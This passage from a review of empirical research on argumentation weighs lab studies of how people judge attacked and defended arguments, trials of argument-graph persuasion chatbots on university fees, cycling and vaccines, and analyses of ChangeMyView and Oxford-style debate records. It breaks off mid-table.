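Confidence in A fell and partly recovered in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The recovery also did not depend on whether a participant preferred C to D. Rahwan and colleagues take this as evidence for preferred semantics. But with about two dozen people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. If the finding is right, when the advisor faces two opposite worries about weight, a listener will probably count both against the programme, even though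 they cannot both be true.

Cramer and Guillaume (2019) ran a larger test, reported in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*. They gave 61 undergraduates graphs of three to eight arguments, with 12 graphs and 60 arguments in all. To keep out background knowledge, they set every argument on an imaginary island whose inhabitants say where treasure is and which of their neighbours are untrustworthy. Participants saw the text and a drawing of the graph. They marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed it in a small group, and then gave a final individual answer.

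CF2, one of the six semantics compared, splits the graph into groups of arguments linked by cycles of attack. It works through the groups in the direction of the attacks, and in each one accepts as many arguments as possible without a conflict, leaving out any that an earlier group has defeated. Suppose three islanders stand in a ring, each calling the next a liar, and all three also call a fourth islander a liar. Under CF2, every extension accepts one of the three, so the fourth is always rejected. Under preferred semantics, none of the three can defend themselves without a contradiction, so all four remain undecided.

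The table shows how often three of the semantics predicted the final answers. Participants are "coherent" if more than 80% of their answers followed the basic rules common to all six semantics.

| | All 61 participants | 49 coherent participants | 27 coherent participants who departed from grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
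| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |

CF2 and grounded semantics did equally well overall, and the three semantics that the table omits did worse than CF2 in every column. The success of grounded semantics is less impressive than it looks, because it leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, and a participant who always ticked "undecided" would have matched it in 80% of cases. Its low score in the last column is also expected, because Cramer and Guillaume selected these participants for giving coherent answers that grounded semantics did not predict. The comparison between CF2 and preferred semantics is fairer, and it favours CF2. An earlier experiment by the same pair, with three simpler graphs, also favoured CF2 over preferred semantics, but grounded semantics did worse than both. They suspect that the later experiment's harder task led more people to answer "undecided".

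CF2 failed on one graph, which contained a ring of six attacks. Cramer and van der Torre (2019), in *SCF2*, designed a new semantics partly to fix this. Under SCF2, outside rings with an odd number of attacks, an extension that contains no attacker of an argument must include that argument. They report that SCF2 fits the island data better than any existing semantics, but they already knew those data when they proposed it, and they call the evidence preliminary.

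It is uncertain how far these findings apply to ordinary reasoning. Before they began, participants in the island experiment received worked examples with the correct answers and were told to trust every islander unless they had a good reason not to. The experiment therefore measures how people apply a newly learned rule to larger graphs.

### Subjects on which readers already have opinions

People bring their own knowledge to arguments about realistic topics. Polberg and Hunter describe an experiment from 2014 in which Federico Cerutti, Nava Tintarev and Nir Oren wrote short scenes on four topics, including a political debate. In the debate, a politician says that a region would be poorer if it became independent, and a financial expert presents a document showing that it would not. Most readers sided with the expert. Other readers saw a longer version, in which the moderator mentions more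 recent research that disputes the document. Most of them could not decide who was right. The rebuttal cancelled the expert's advantage without restoring the politician's claim. Some answers had nothing to do with the text. One reader of a scene about the weather refused to believe any forecast because forecasts are "notoriously inaccurate".

Polberg and Hunter's own experiment followed readers through a whole dialogue. They wrote two conversations about flu vaccines, divided each into five stages, and collected 40 sets of answers per conversation from 69 people on Amazon's crowdworking site. At every stage, participants said how far they agreed with each statement, why, and whether each later statement was a reason for or against the earlier ones. The first conversation contained these statements:

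- (A) Hospital staff do not need flu shots.
- (B) They meet the virus often, so shots would help to keep them healthy.
- (C) The virus is only airborne, so a mask is enough.
- (D) The virus also spreads by touch.
- (E) The vaccine causes flu.
- (F) It does not, but people mistake its side effects for flu.

The intended attacks were B on A, C and E on B, D on C, and F on E. At each stage, at most half of the 40 readers identified all the intended attacks. Only 30% did so at the last stage, and only seven readers did so throughout. Although F flatly denies E, just over half saw it as a reason against E, and 22.5% called it a reason for E. Polberg and Hunter accept that the task may have been confusing. Even so, a system built on the assumption that its users see every intended attack will often be wrong about them.

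With the intended graph, one can work out what Dung's semantics predicts for A at each stage and compare it with what readers did:

| Stage | New statement | Formal status of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | out |
| 2 | C | in |
| 3 | D | out |
| 4 | E | in |
| 5 | F | out |

The formal verdict changes four times, but few readers changed their opinion of A. Of the 40 readers, 75% disagreed with A at all five stages, 17.5% agreed with it at all five, and only the other three people changed their position. Nobody switched sides on B. The average change in a rating was less than one step on the seven-step scale. Most of these readers had not heard the statements before, so they cannot have discounted them as familiar.

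Readers mostly avoided believing both an argument and its attacker. Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus, in a separate study, found 78% adherence to this rule, and Polberg and Hunter found a similar rate. Polberg and Hunter's readers were less willing to believe an argument merely because they disbelieved everything that attacked it. Objections of their own would explain this, and some readers included such objections in their written explanations. But eight people in the first conversation and five in the second gave no reasons for their judgements of unfamiliar statements. Most people also used more than three levels of agreement, which the labels in, out and undecided cannot represent.

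In the second conversation, about whether the vaccine is safe for children, a few more people changed their minds, but mostly in the wrong direction. Some came to distrust the vaccine after reading the false claim that it contained mercury. The correction, that the manufacturers had removed the mercury-based preservative from the children's version more than 15 years earlier, did not restore their trust. Some could not check it, and others took it as an admission that the substance had been dangerous, so for them the rebuttal supported the objection. Only a handful of people reacted this way, so the experiment cannot show how common this is.

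### Values and the choice of a winner

People may also keep accepting an attacked argument because it promotes a value they care about. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength* reports four experiments with students in Argentina that tested Bench-Capon's theory, in which an attack fails if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacking argument's. The researchers compared three ways of predicting which arguments a student would accept. One used the full value-based theory, another used Dung's theory with the defeats that the student perceived, and the simplest left out attacks and predicted that the student would accept the arguments that promoted their preferred value.

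| Experiment | Participants | Preferred value only | Value-based theory | Dung's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking another person's insulin | 64 | 71.9% | 69.6% | 66.4% |
| The same, with numerical ratings of values | 62 | 62.9% | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Illegally obtained evidence | 56 | 59.8% | 49.1% | 44.6% |

The simplest method did best in two of the three experiments, although the differences in the first were within the margin of error. Another method did better when students rated each value's importance separately instead of comparing values directly. So the experiments support the claim that values predict acceptance about as well as attacks do, and sometimes better, but they do not show that attacks are irrelevant.

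The dispute about evidence had only two arguments. One was that a suspect should be convicted because the evidence shows guilt, and the other was that the court cannot use the evidence because the police obtained it illegally. Most students agreed that the objection attacked the case for conviction and that the case for conviction did not attack the objection. By Bench-Capon's rule, every audience should then accept the objection, and an audience that puts evidence above legality should accept both arguments. But 45% chose the case for conviction as the winner, 27% chose the objection and 14% chose both. In the group that the researchers used for their main comparison, nine students put evidence first, and eight of them accepted only the case for conviction, treating the objection as defeated although nothing attacked it. The question may have encouraged this, because it asked which argument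 they would accept "as the winner", and choosing two winners sounds odd even when "both" is an option.

In a last experiment, 74 students considered the same dispute in two versions, one about conviction and one about acquittal. About a fifth of them changed how important they considered evidence relative to legality between the versions, with a slight tendency to favour whichever value helped the suspect. A user model that records a person's values only once may therefore become inaccurate when the conclusion changes.

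In the second insulin experiment, 19 of the 62 students also added arguments of their own when asked what was missing. Eleven of these additions opposed the claim that a poor diabetic need not replace the insulin she took, for example on the grounds that the owner might run out and die. Almost nobody had accepted this claim, even though no argument in the researchers' graph attacked it.

### Forecasts and standards

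Defenders of a semantics hold that it is a standard for reasoning, not a forecast of how people reason. If they are right, none of these results refutes it. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues, including Prakken, make this argument against Rahwan, noting that people reason badly about probabilities but nobody revises probability theory for that reason. Likewise, readers may be mistaken when they lose confidence in an argument after someone has fully answered the only objection to it. The experiments also give little support to Void Precedence, which ranks unattacked arguments above all attacked ones, because they compare an argument only with itself before and after an attack, never with a different argument.

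Rahwan and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. Researchers usually defend a semantics by showing that it gives the intuitive result in some example, and the intuition is generally their own. When the philosopher John Horty questioned floating conclusions in 2002, he wrote "I have not done a formal survey" and then reported that most people he had shown his example to were suspicious. If such reactions count as evidence at all, a controlled experiment is a better way to collect them. But the data are still only one input into a theory of good argument. Prakken's compromise is that a normative theory should use concepts that people find natural, so that they can follow it, while its particular rules need a philosophical defence.

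The objection does not apply to a system whose purpose is to persuade, because such a system needs to predict what its user will believe, whether or not the user ought to believe it. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues agree, arguing that persuasiveness is psychological and so psychological experiments bear on it. *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* likewise holds that AI needs to take account of how people actually argue if it is to interact with them meaningfully.

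Rahwan and colleagues suggest that an artificial agent may do better to avoid any topic that would reveal an objection, even one it can answer, but should have a rebuttal ready in case the user raises it. They base this on their ratings, which stay at 5.9 when readers never think of the objection and end at 5.2 when readers meet it together with its answer. The advice assumes that the user will not come across the objection elsewhere. It also rests on small stories about car batteries, and readers of the vaccine conversations hardly changed their views in either direction. A student who is anxious about studying already has the objection in mind, so silence has no such advantage. The rating is then 4.0 if the objection goes unanswered and 5.2 if it is answered.

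## Trials of chatbots that argue from a graph

The ratings of attacked and defended arguments came from people reading someone else's dispute. A chatbot with a prepared argument graph allows a more direct test, because the user raises the objections and the program answers them. Researchers ask for the user's opinion before and after the conversation and use the graph to determine which side formally won, so they can compare the formal result with the user's change in belief in the same dialogue.

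### The university-fees trial

Hadoux and colleagues tested their persuasion system in arguments about the £9,000 annual fee at UK universities. The system plans its replies from a model of the user's beliefs and concerns. The researchers recruited 261 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and obtained usable results from 245.

Each person first answered on a slider from −3 (firmly against abolishing the fee) to 3 (firmly for abolishing it). The slider did not accept 0, so everyone had to take a side. The chatbot argued for the opposite side, and the person then answered again. About four in five wanted to abolish the fee, so the chatbot usually defended it.

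The team wrote 146 arguments using material from newspapers and online forums, and arranged them in two graphs, one for each side. Many arguments appear in both graphs with their roles reversed, so that a defence of the fee in one is an objection in the other. Users picked their objections from a menu instead of typing them.

Of the 245 people, 126 talked to the strategic system. The other 119 talked to a baseline system that had the same graphs, menus and rules but chose at random among the counterarguments to what the user had just said. Both systems therefore gave relevant replies, so the trial tests only whether choosing strategically among them makes a difference.

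| | Strategic system | Random system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change towards the chatbot's side | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Users who moved towards the chatbot's side | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Users who did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Users who moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| p-value for change within the group | 0.018 | 0.836 |

Both changes are small. A change of 0.162 is less than 3% of the slider's six-point range. Only the strategic system's users changed significantly by the usual threshold of 0.05 for the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real change. Hadoux and colleagues conclude that the strategic system seems better at changing beliefs.

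### Why the trial does not show that planning helped

That conclusion does not follow, because one group can fall just below the threshold and the other above it even if the two systems are equally persuasive. Showing that one system was more persuasive would require a test of the difference between the two groups' changes, which the journal article does not report. In its direct comparison of the groups' beliefs, they did not differ significantly before the dialogue (p = 0.713) or after it (p = 0.986).

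The published averages show that the missing test, if done as an ordinary t-test, would have given a p-value of 0.5 or more. Ignoring direction, answers moved by an average of 0.308 with the strategic system and 0.321 with the random one. Given the mean changes in the table, the standard deviations must be at least 0.26 and 0.29. The standard error of the difference between the mean changes is therefore at least 0.035, while the observed difference is 0.023.

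The tests within each group also appear to contain a mistake. The chatbot succeeds when users who wanted to abolish the fee give a lower answer and when users who wanted to keep it give a higher one. The mean changes in the table account for these opposite directions, but the p-values apparently do not. With the random system, users who wanted to abolish the fee moved 0.094 towards the chatbot's side, and those who wanted to keep it moved 0.309. A test on only the users who wanted to abolish the fee gives p = 0.165. Adding the other users, who moved further in the intended direction, should strengthen the evidence, yet the p-value for everyone together is 0.836, as one would expect if the rises and falls cancelled each other out. Combining the published results for the two graphs with the signs aligned gives p-values of roughly 0.05 for the random system and 0.002 for the strategic one. This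 calculation is approximate, but it removes most of the contrast on which the conclusion depends.

Hadoux and colleagues described their system as "superior to a baseline system" in the abstract of their 2021 preprint. In the journal abstract they say only that they compared the two, but in the article's closing discussion they still say that the strategic choices outperform the baseline.

It is also uncertain how much of the change either chatbot caused, because no group answered the question twice without a conversation. People's answers vary a little from one moment to the next, so someone whose first answer was more extreme than usual will tend to give a milder one the second time. Since the chatbot always took the opposite side, this shift looks like persuasion in the results.

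### Dialogues in which every objection was answered

The dialogues that Hadoux and colleagues call complete are the most informative about the value of rebuttals. In a complete dialogue, the chatbot has answered every objection the user raised, and the user has never said that the menu lacked a suitable objection. The chatbot's claim is accepted in all these dialogues under both Dung's grounded and preferred semantics, so the chatbot has formally won whichever system chose its replies.

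| Mean change towards the chatbot's side | Strategic system | Random system |
|---|---|---|
| Complete dialogues | 0.165 (104 people) | 0.203 (77 people) |
| Incomplete dialogues | 0.152 (22 people) | 0.022 (42 people) |

A formal win therefore came with a shift of about 3% of the scale. Of the 104 people who formally lost to the strategic system, 56% moved towards its position, but 37.5% moved away from it. In complete dialogues, the random system's average shift was slightly higher, which is further evidence against a benefit from planning. The strategic system completed 83% of its dialogues, against 65% for the random system, mainly because the random system more often left an objection unanswered.

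The second column suggests that answering every objection may help, since the random system achieved almost nothing in incomplete dialogues. The first column shows hardly any gap between complete and incomplete dialogues. Neither comparison is a fair test, because the user's choices partly determine whether a dialogue is complete. People who cannot find their objection on the menu may hold more unusual or more settled views than people who can. A better experiment would take users who had all raised the same objection and randomly choose which of them receive a rebuttal.

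Complete dialogues may have had so little effect partly because users did not think their objections had been answered. The researchers decided which arguments attack which, and they acknowledge that they did not check these attacks with participants, so a reply that defeats an objection in the graph may seem irrelevant to the person who raised it. In Polberg and Hunter's flu-vaccine conversations, at most half of the readers at any stage identified all the intended attacks.

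The number of objections might also matter. In dialogues where neither side used more than one argument per turn, the beliefs of people using the strategic system moved by 0.216, compared with 0.038 in dialogues that branched. With the random system, the figures were 0.148 and 0.119. The direction of these differences agrees with the h-categoriser and DF-QuAD, in which an objection still weakens an argument somewhat after it has been answered. But people who picked three objections from a menu were probably harder to persuade from the start. Hadoux and colleagues found no significant relationship between belief change and the length of a dialogue, measured in turns or in arguments.

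### Matching replies to the user's concerns

Two other trials tested a simpler strategy: choosing the rebuttal that addresses what the user cares about. In Hadoux and Hunter's *Comfort or safety?* (2019), a chatbot tried to convince commuters to cycle to work. It had a graph of 51 arguments, each labelled with one or more of eight concerns, such as time, health and comfort. Decision trees used a user's personality and sex to predict which concerns mattered more to them. If a user objected that cycling takes longer, for instance, the chatbot could reply that cyclists don't need to look for parking or that quiet roads make the journey more relaxing, and it picked whichever matched the predicted preferences.

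Fifty people talked to this chatbot and 49 to one that chose its counterarguments at random. On a scale from −5 to 5, the mean change was 0.33 with this chatbot and −0.06 with the random one. About a quarter of each group moved towards cycling (26% and 22%), and the main difference was in how many moved away from it (12% and 24%). Most people did not move. Most already agreed that they should cycle to work, which left limited room for persuasion, and the average dialogue lasted only 4.2 messages.

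Hadoux and Hunter report a significant difference between the concern-based and random chatbots, with p between 0.01 and 0.035. They tested the random chatbot's results against the concern-based chatbot's results, which they treated as exact expected values. But those expected values come from only 50 people and are themselves uncertain. The percentages correspond to 13 people who moved towards cycling, 6 who moved away and 31 who did not change with the concern-based chatbot, against 11, 12 and 26 with the random one. A standard chi-square test that treats both groups as samples gives p ≈ 0.27. Hadoux and Hunter also write that more people went from a negative to a positive view with their method, but their table gives 6% for both chatbots.

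Chalaguine and Hunter (2020) found a much larger effect in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, where users typed their own arguments against university fees. The chatbot used a graph of 1,288 arguments that the researchers had collected from the public. It turned each message into a list of numbers, looked for the most similar argument in the graph, and replied with one of that argument's counterarguments. When it found no match, it used one of seven default arguments for keeping the fees, which the public had also supplied and voted on.

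The random version picked any counterargument to the matched argument. The strategic version first classified the concern in the user's message, such as student finance or fairness, and replied with a counterargument about the same concern, or with a default argument if there was none. Fifty people talked to each version:

| | Concern-based chatbot | Random chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards keeping the fees | 23 | 4 |
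| Moved away from keeping the fees | 1 | 5 |
| Mean change on a five-step scale | 0.62 | 0 |
| Found the chatbot's arguments relevant | 31 | 21 |
| Felt that it had addressed all their points | 10 | 13 |

The difference between 23 and 4 is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the concern-based chatbot learned to classify concerns partly from the random chatbot's conversations, so the random chatbot must have run first. The researchers therefore cannot have randomly assigned people to the two versions over the same period, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

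The result is also hard to reconcile with the first fees trial. Both strategic systems defended the same fees, but users moved by about 16% of the scale in one trial and 2% in the other. One trial used a fine-grained slider and the other used five labelled answers, but this difference seems unlikely to account for the whole gap. A relevant reply may be more convincing to people who typed their own objection than to people who picked one from a list. A trial that randomly assigned people from the same group to type objections or pick them from a menu could test this.

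The concern-based chatbot persuaded more people, although slightly fewer felt that it had dealt with all their points, so more complete rebuttal does not explain the effect, even if it is real. Of the 12 arguments in an average chat, seven were defaults and only five replied to a matched argument in the graph. In formal terms, many of the users' objections were undefeated at the end. The replies were more relevant, but an argument graph does not record relevance unless somebody adds labels for it.

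Chalaguine and Hunter mention a precedent for this approach, a chatbot that gave meat eaters reasons to eat less meat, chosen to fit concerns such as health or the environment, without interpreting their replies. *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2019) also reports that information about the types of argument and the concerns involved can make a chatbot more persuasive.

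### Vaccines and genetically modified food

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chalaguine and Hunter built a chatbot for people reluctant to be vaccinated. Chalaguine describes the trial in a conference talk, *Can ChatGPT convince you to get a COVID19 vaccine?* People gave so few distinct reasons that the team replaced the objections in the graph with concerns, such as side effects or the speed of the vaccine's development. The first version had seven concerns with two to four replies each, all checked by a healthcare professional. A simple classifier identified the concern in each typed message.

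The team recruited 300 people who said they were undecided or unlikely to get the vaccine. Of the 240 who talked to the chatbot, 20% became more willing, and nobody became less willing. The remaining 60 read the arguments on a static web page. Some went from a negative to a neutral answer, but none became positive. Chalaguine takes this as evidence that a conversation persuades better than a static page. The comparison is limited because the control group was small and Chalaguine does not say in the talk how many people in that group became more willing.

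Users rarely attacked the chatbot's replies. A user told that short-term side effects were mild would not dispute it but would ask about long-term ones. Chalaguine observed this for vaccines and says it does not happen on every topic. On topics where it does, a persuader needs many different objections in the graph, each with a good reply, and has little use for long chains of attack and counterattack. Reinstatement still matters, but mostly in its shortest form, with one objection and one rebuttal.

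Sacha Altay and colleagues used an even simpler structure, a menu of common questions with prepared answers. According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, they reasoned that small-group discussion changes minds better than one-way presentation because people can raise their own counterarguments, but that it is hard to offer to many people. A menu lets each user go straight to the relevant rebuttals.

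*Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022) reviews both of Altay's studies. In the vaccine study, the share of French participants who did not intend to get vaccinated fell from 36% to 29% after about five minutes with the chatbot. The control group read 90 words from a government website. The fall could have several causes, because the chatbot's users could choose their questions but also received more information, spent longer on it and could ask why they should trust the researchers.

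The study on genetically modified food had better controls. The chatbot improved attitudes more than a short description of the technology or a statement of the scientific consensus did, but not more than a page that displayed all the counterarguments at once. People spent longer on that page than with the chatbot, and this time partly explained the change in their attitudes. So the rebuttals had an effect, but letting users choose among them had no measurable added benefit.

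Brand and Stafford then tested the effect of choice on its own. They recruited 716 people in the UK who had said they were against or neutral about COVID-19 vaccines, and adapted Altay's material into 20 short question-and-answer dialogues. Half the participants chose which four dialogues to read, while the other half received four at random. Everyone saw the same statement about who the researchers were and why people could trust them.

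| People who did not intend to get vaccinated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their questions (357 people) | 194 | 167 |
| Received random questions (359 people) | 189 | 150 |

Attitudes improved by about the same amount in both groups, and choosing did not make the material more engaging. Intentions shifted slightly more in the group without a choice, but not by enough to suggest a real difference. Brand and Stafford had registered the opposite prediction before collecting data. Their trial had about seven times as many participants as either trial of concerns, and its two groups differed only in whether people could choose, so it deserves more weight.

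It does not settle the matter, though. All 20 dialogues dealt with common worries about vaccines, so even a random selection was likely to include something relevant. Participants also had to take one dialogue from each of four topics, so they could not concentrate on a single worry. And again, every group received some material, so part of the shift may have other causes. Brand and Stafford think it unlikely that people had merely drifted back from extreme first answers, because those who were against vaccines changed their intentions less often than those who were neutral.

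### What a menu leaves out

A menu helps researchers because the program cannot misunderstand an objection, every user sees the same wording, and the researchers know which arguments each person used. Hadoux and colleagues needed to know the arguments used to tell which dialogues were complete. When they built the system, they also doubted that software could interpret free text well enough.

The drawback of these menus is that the system's designers decide which objections a user can raise. In the university-fees trial, users said at least once that no listed objection fitted in 15.1% of dialogues with the strategic system and 18.5% of those with the random one, even though each graph had over 100 arguments. Hadoux and colleagues accept that the graphs should have contained more. The true share of dialogues with a missing objection is probably higher, because some users will have settled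 for the nearest one listed. There is no comparable figure for the cycling trial, because a single option covered both having no objection and having one that the menu lacked.

Gaps like these affect what a formal win means. If a designer omits from the graph the objections that the system cannot answer, the system will win every dialogue and appear in the record to have answered everything the user said. The omission can be unintentional, because people who compile arguments from newspapers and forums will miss some of the personal reasons, such as a sick parent or a bad experience at school, that decide the question for an individual.

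A menu can also suggest objections that the user had never considered. The cycling chatbot's interface could show two of its own arguments with four counterarguments to each, so a user had to read eight objections to cycling to pick one. The chatbot then answered only the ones the user selected. In the experiments by Rahwan and colleagues, readers' confidence in a claim fell when they saw an objection and recovered only partly after a rebuttal. If menus have the same effect, they make persuasion harder, and the trials may underestimate how persuasive the same arguments could be in an ordinary conversation. None of these trials compared people who saw a menu with people who did not.

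Free text lets users raise any objection, but the chatbot may not be able to answer it. Only about three in ten users of Chalaguine and Hunter's chatbots felt that the program had understood them throughout. When the chatbot has no suitable counterargument, it gives a default argument that changes the subject, which would count as failing to reply under the rules of a strict persuasion dialogue. Chalaguine defends this on the grounds that people do the same when they run out of counterarguments. Chatbots built on language models can respond to almost anything a user writes, but they lack the fixed graph that made it possible to say who had won.

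### The cost of a graph and the limits of self-report

Preparing a graph takes far more work than using it. Chalaguine and colleagues noted in 2018 that formal models of argument do not include methods for collecting and organizing the arguments on a topic. For the university-fees trial, the team had to write 146 arguments and connect them. Before the first conversation, they also needed about 1,670 sets of answers: 1,040 to estimate how strongly people believe each argument, at least 520 to label the arguments with concerns, and 110 to rank the concerns. The resulting system did not clearly outperform one that chose arguments at random from the same graph.

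There are cheaper ways to collect arguments. In *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots* (2018), Chalaguine, Hamilton, Hunter and Potts propose using a simple chatbot that knows little or nothing about the topic and keeps people talking with general questions. The vaccine project added new concerns after each batch of about 60 conversations. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), a survey of the field, overstates the case when it cites this project as proof that a persuasive chatbot does not need much data. The graph grew from seven concerns to about 20 during the trial, and Chalaguine says that people's reasons were unusually uniform on this subject. Medical topics also require an expert to check every reply, and crowdsourcing cannot replace that check.

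All the belief changes in these trials are self-reported. Hadoux and colleagues point out that people may misunderstand the question, move the slider carelessly or lie, and they suggest combining several simple yes-or-no questions instead. Participants might also give the answer they think the researchers want. This would inflate the change in both groups, which is a reason to rely more on comparisons between chatbots than on the change after any one of them.

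In the trials by Hadoux, Hunter and Chalaguine, and in Brand and Stafford's, the researchers took the second measurement straight after the conversation, so the results do not show whether the change lasted even a day. The researchers also did not observe behaviour. Hadoux and colleagues accept that intending to do something is different from doing it, and Chalaguine's team could not find out whether the people who became more willing to get the vaccine ever got it.

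## What records of real debates show

In the chatbot trials, researchers wrote the arguments and recruited the users. Forums and public debates provide far more material, from people who argue because they want to. But nobody assigns the replies at random, so it is easier to see which kinds of exchange accompany a change of mind than to tell what caused it.

### Deltas, audience swings and reader votes

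Much of this research uses ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit. It opened in January 2013 and had over 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). A poster states a view, gives reasons for it in at least 500 characters and accepts that it may be flawed. Other users, the challengers, argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster replies to it with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed.

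*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reproduces part of one discussion, in which the poster wanted schools to pay teachers more if their subjects are short of staff:

1. A challenger objected that supply and demand should not govern a public good such as teaching.
2. The poster replied that the military already pays more for scarce skills such as languages.
3. The challenger answered that those jobs carry different responsibilities, whereas all teachers are teachers, and suggested raising everyone's pay.
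4. The poster agreed that all teachers should earn enough and awarded a delta.

Here the challenger is the persuader and the poster is the persuadee. In an argument graph, the third comment defeats the second, which reinstates the objection. The poster's view is therefore labelled "out", which agrees with the delta.

Researchers use two other kinds of record as well:

| Record | Who judges | What decides the outcome |
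|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | the poster | a delta for a comment that changed the poster's view |
| Intelligence Squared, a US series of Oxford-style debates | the live audience, voting before and after | which side's share of the vote grows more |
| Debate.org, a debating website | readers | points for convincing arguments, sources, conduct, and spelling and grammar |

Deltas and before-and-after votes record whether people say they changed their minds, while points on Debate.org record who voters thought argued better. Voters on Debate.org also give their own position before and after the debate, so researchers can identify those who changed sides.

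An audience swing is a net figure. In an Intelligence Squared debate on whether millennials "stand a chance", the winning side gained 20 percentage points and the losing side gained 5. Both sides gained because fewer people were undecided at the end, so the winners may not have converted any opponents.

### How long to keep arguing

Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, analysed 18,363 ChangeMyView discussions and tested their predictions on another 2,263. Even though posters on this forum invite disagreement, about 70% of the busier discussions ended without the poster awarding a delta, the forum's mark for a reply that changed their view.

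Challengers who went back and forth with the poster did better than those who commented once. This is consistent with the claim in formal models that answering objections matters, since a challenger's later comments usually respond to the poster's defence. The advantage disappeared in long exchanges. Challengers who wrote five comments succeeded about once in 3,000 exchanges, and none succeeded in the 129 exchanges where they wrote six or more.

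The length of an exchange is partly a result of its outcome. A poster who is convinced by the second comment has little reason to go on arguing, so the long exchanges mostly involve posters who have already resisted several replies. These figures are therefore a good reason to expect little from a fifth reply, but they don't show that it makes anyone more stubborn. For the same reason, they are weaker evidence than they seem against Dung's theory, in which the last unanswered argument settles a chain of any length.

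*Changing Views* (2019) describes another way the formal result and the belief can differ. One participant has clearly run out of arguments but holds on to the original claim.

Posters were also more likely to change their view when more people challenged it, although each extra challenger added less. The cause seems to be the variety of objections rather than the number of challengers. When several challengers joined the same line of argument, they succeeded less often than a single challenger who made the same number of replies. This also fits the formal models, because under grounded semantics a view survives only if its defender can answer every objection. In discussions with at least ten challengers, each of the first two was about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Early entry also helped people who were new to the forum.

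### Wording and openness to change

To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each successful line of argument with an unsuccessful one that used similar words against the same post. In one pair, the poster thought that drivers should choose their own speed as long as they are not reckless. One challenger asked who would define "reckless" and how courts would assign blame after an accident. The other described a driver going 35 miles per hour in the same lane as one who wants to go 65, and explained that with speed limits, drivers know what to expect from each other. Only the second challenger earned a delta. Under Dung's theory, the two objections have the same status if the poster answers neither.

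A program trained on 3,456 such pairs then had to pick the winner in 807 new ones. It was right 65.1% of the time when it compared the challenger's words with the poster's and 59.6% when it used only the challenger's vocabulary, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful clue was that successful challengers used different content words from the post. They also wrote more, linked to more sources and used calmer language.

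New words may indicate new considerations, which would fit the idea that a good objection is one the poster has not already answered. Tan and colleagues did not test this, because they designed the pairs to compare phrasing rather than reasoning. *Attentive Interaction Model*, a 2018 ChangeMyView study, aimed to model how a challenger's arguments interact with the poster's reasoning.

Predicting from a post whether its author will change their mind is much harder. People who tried did no better than chance. The best program scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every poster who changed their view above every poster who didn't. Posters who later changed their view wrote "I" more often and "we" less often, but with a score this low, a persuader would gain almost nothing by screening people this way.

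### Whether winners answer their opponents

Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, studied 108 Intelligence Squared debates. Each side makes opening statements, the sides then argue for about half an hour, and everyone closes with a short speech. The researchers looked for words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. They found about ten per debate, and winners adopted more of their opponents' words than losers did (p < 0.01).

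Taking up a point is not the same as rebutting it, so three annotators checked a sample of 50:

| What the other side did with the point | Cases |
|---|---|
| Challenged it | 26 |
| Supported it | 7 |
| Unclear | 4 |
| Not a genuine shared point | 13 |

Zhang and colleagues report that debaters challenged 78% of the valid points, a figure that seems to leave out the unclear cases. Debaters challenged 52% of all 50 points.

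This is the most direct evidence from the debate records that answering objections matters, but it is still indirect because counting shared words does not show whether a challenge succeeded. A side with a stronger case may also find its opponents' points easier to challenge, so the stronger case could explain both the challenges and the victory.

The researchers' measures of how ideas passed between the sides predicted the winner in 63% to 65% of debates, compared with 60% for the audience's laughter and applause. Excluding ties left only 105 debates, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

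### Strong arguments and good style

*Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) used 118 debates from the same series to separate the strength of arguments from their style. Its program divides each debate into topics and labels every topic as strong or weak for each side. In a debate on the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people is a strong topic for abolitionists, however they phrase it. The program infers which topics are strong from features of language that were associated with winning in other debates, without anyone labeling the topics in advance.

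The program correctly predicted the winners of 87 debates (73.7%), against 78 (66.1%) for a program that used the same features of language without topic strength. But 87 was the best result from several ways of starting the calculation, and the worst gave 80 (67.8%). The advantage could therefore be much smaller than nine debates.

The program also labelled more of the winners' topics as strong (59.5%, against 54.5% for losers), but for this analysis it was trained on the results of the same debates. More convincing evidence comes from three people who read arguments from 20 debates without knowing who had won. Among the topics they found coherent, they rated 44.4% of the winners' and 30.1% of the losers' as strong. Their agreement was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they read the speakers' own words, so style may have influenced them. This is still some evidence that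 audiences reward better arguments.

When debaters changed the subject, winners moved to a topic that was strong for them 61.4% of the time, compared with 53.6% for losers. Changing the subject may leave an objection unanswered, but a live audience may not notice or mind.

### What readers already believe

Debate.org lets researchers compare individual voters' views with those of the debaters. For *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2018) collected 67,315 debates and 198,759 votes from the site. They selected debates between people with opposing ideologies, such as a liberal and a conservative, and predicted which debater each voter would favour.

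| Accuracy when predicting from | Religion: who convinced a voter who changed position | Politics: who received more points |
|---|---|---|
| The more common result | 56.1% | 50.9% |
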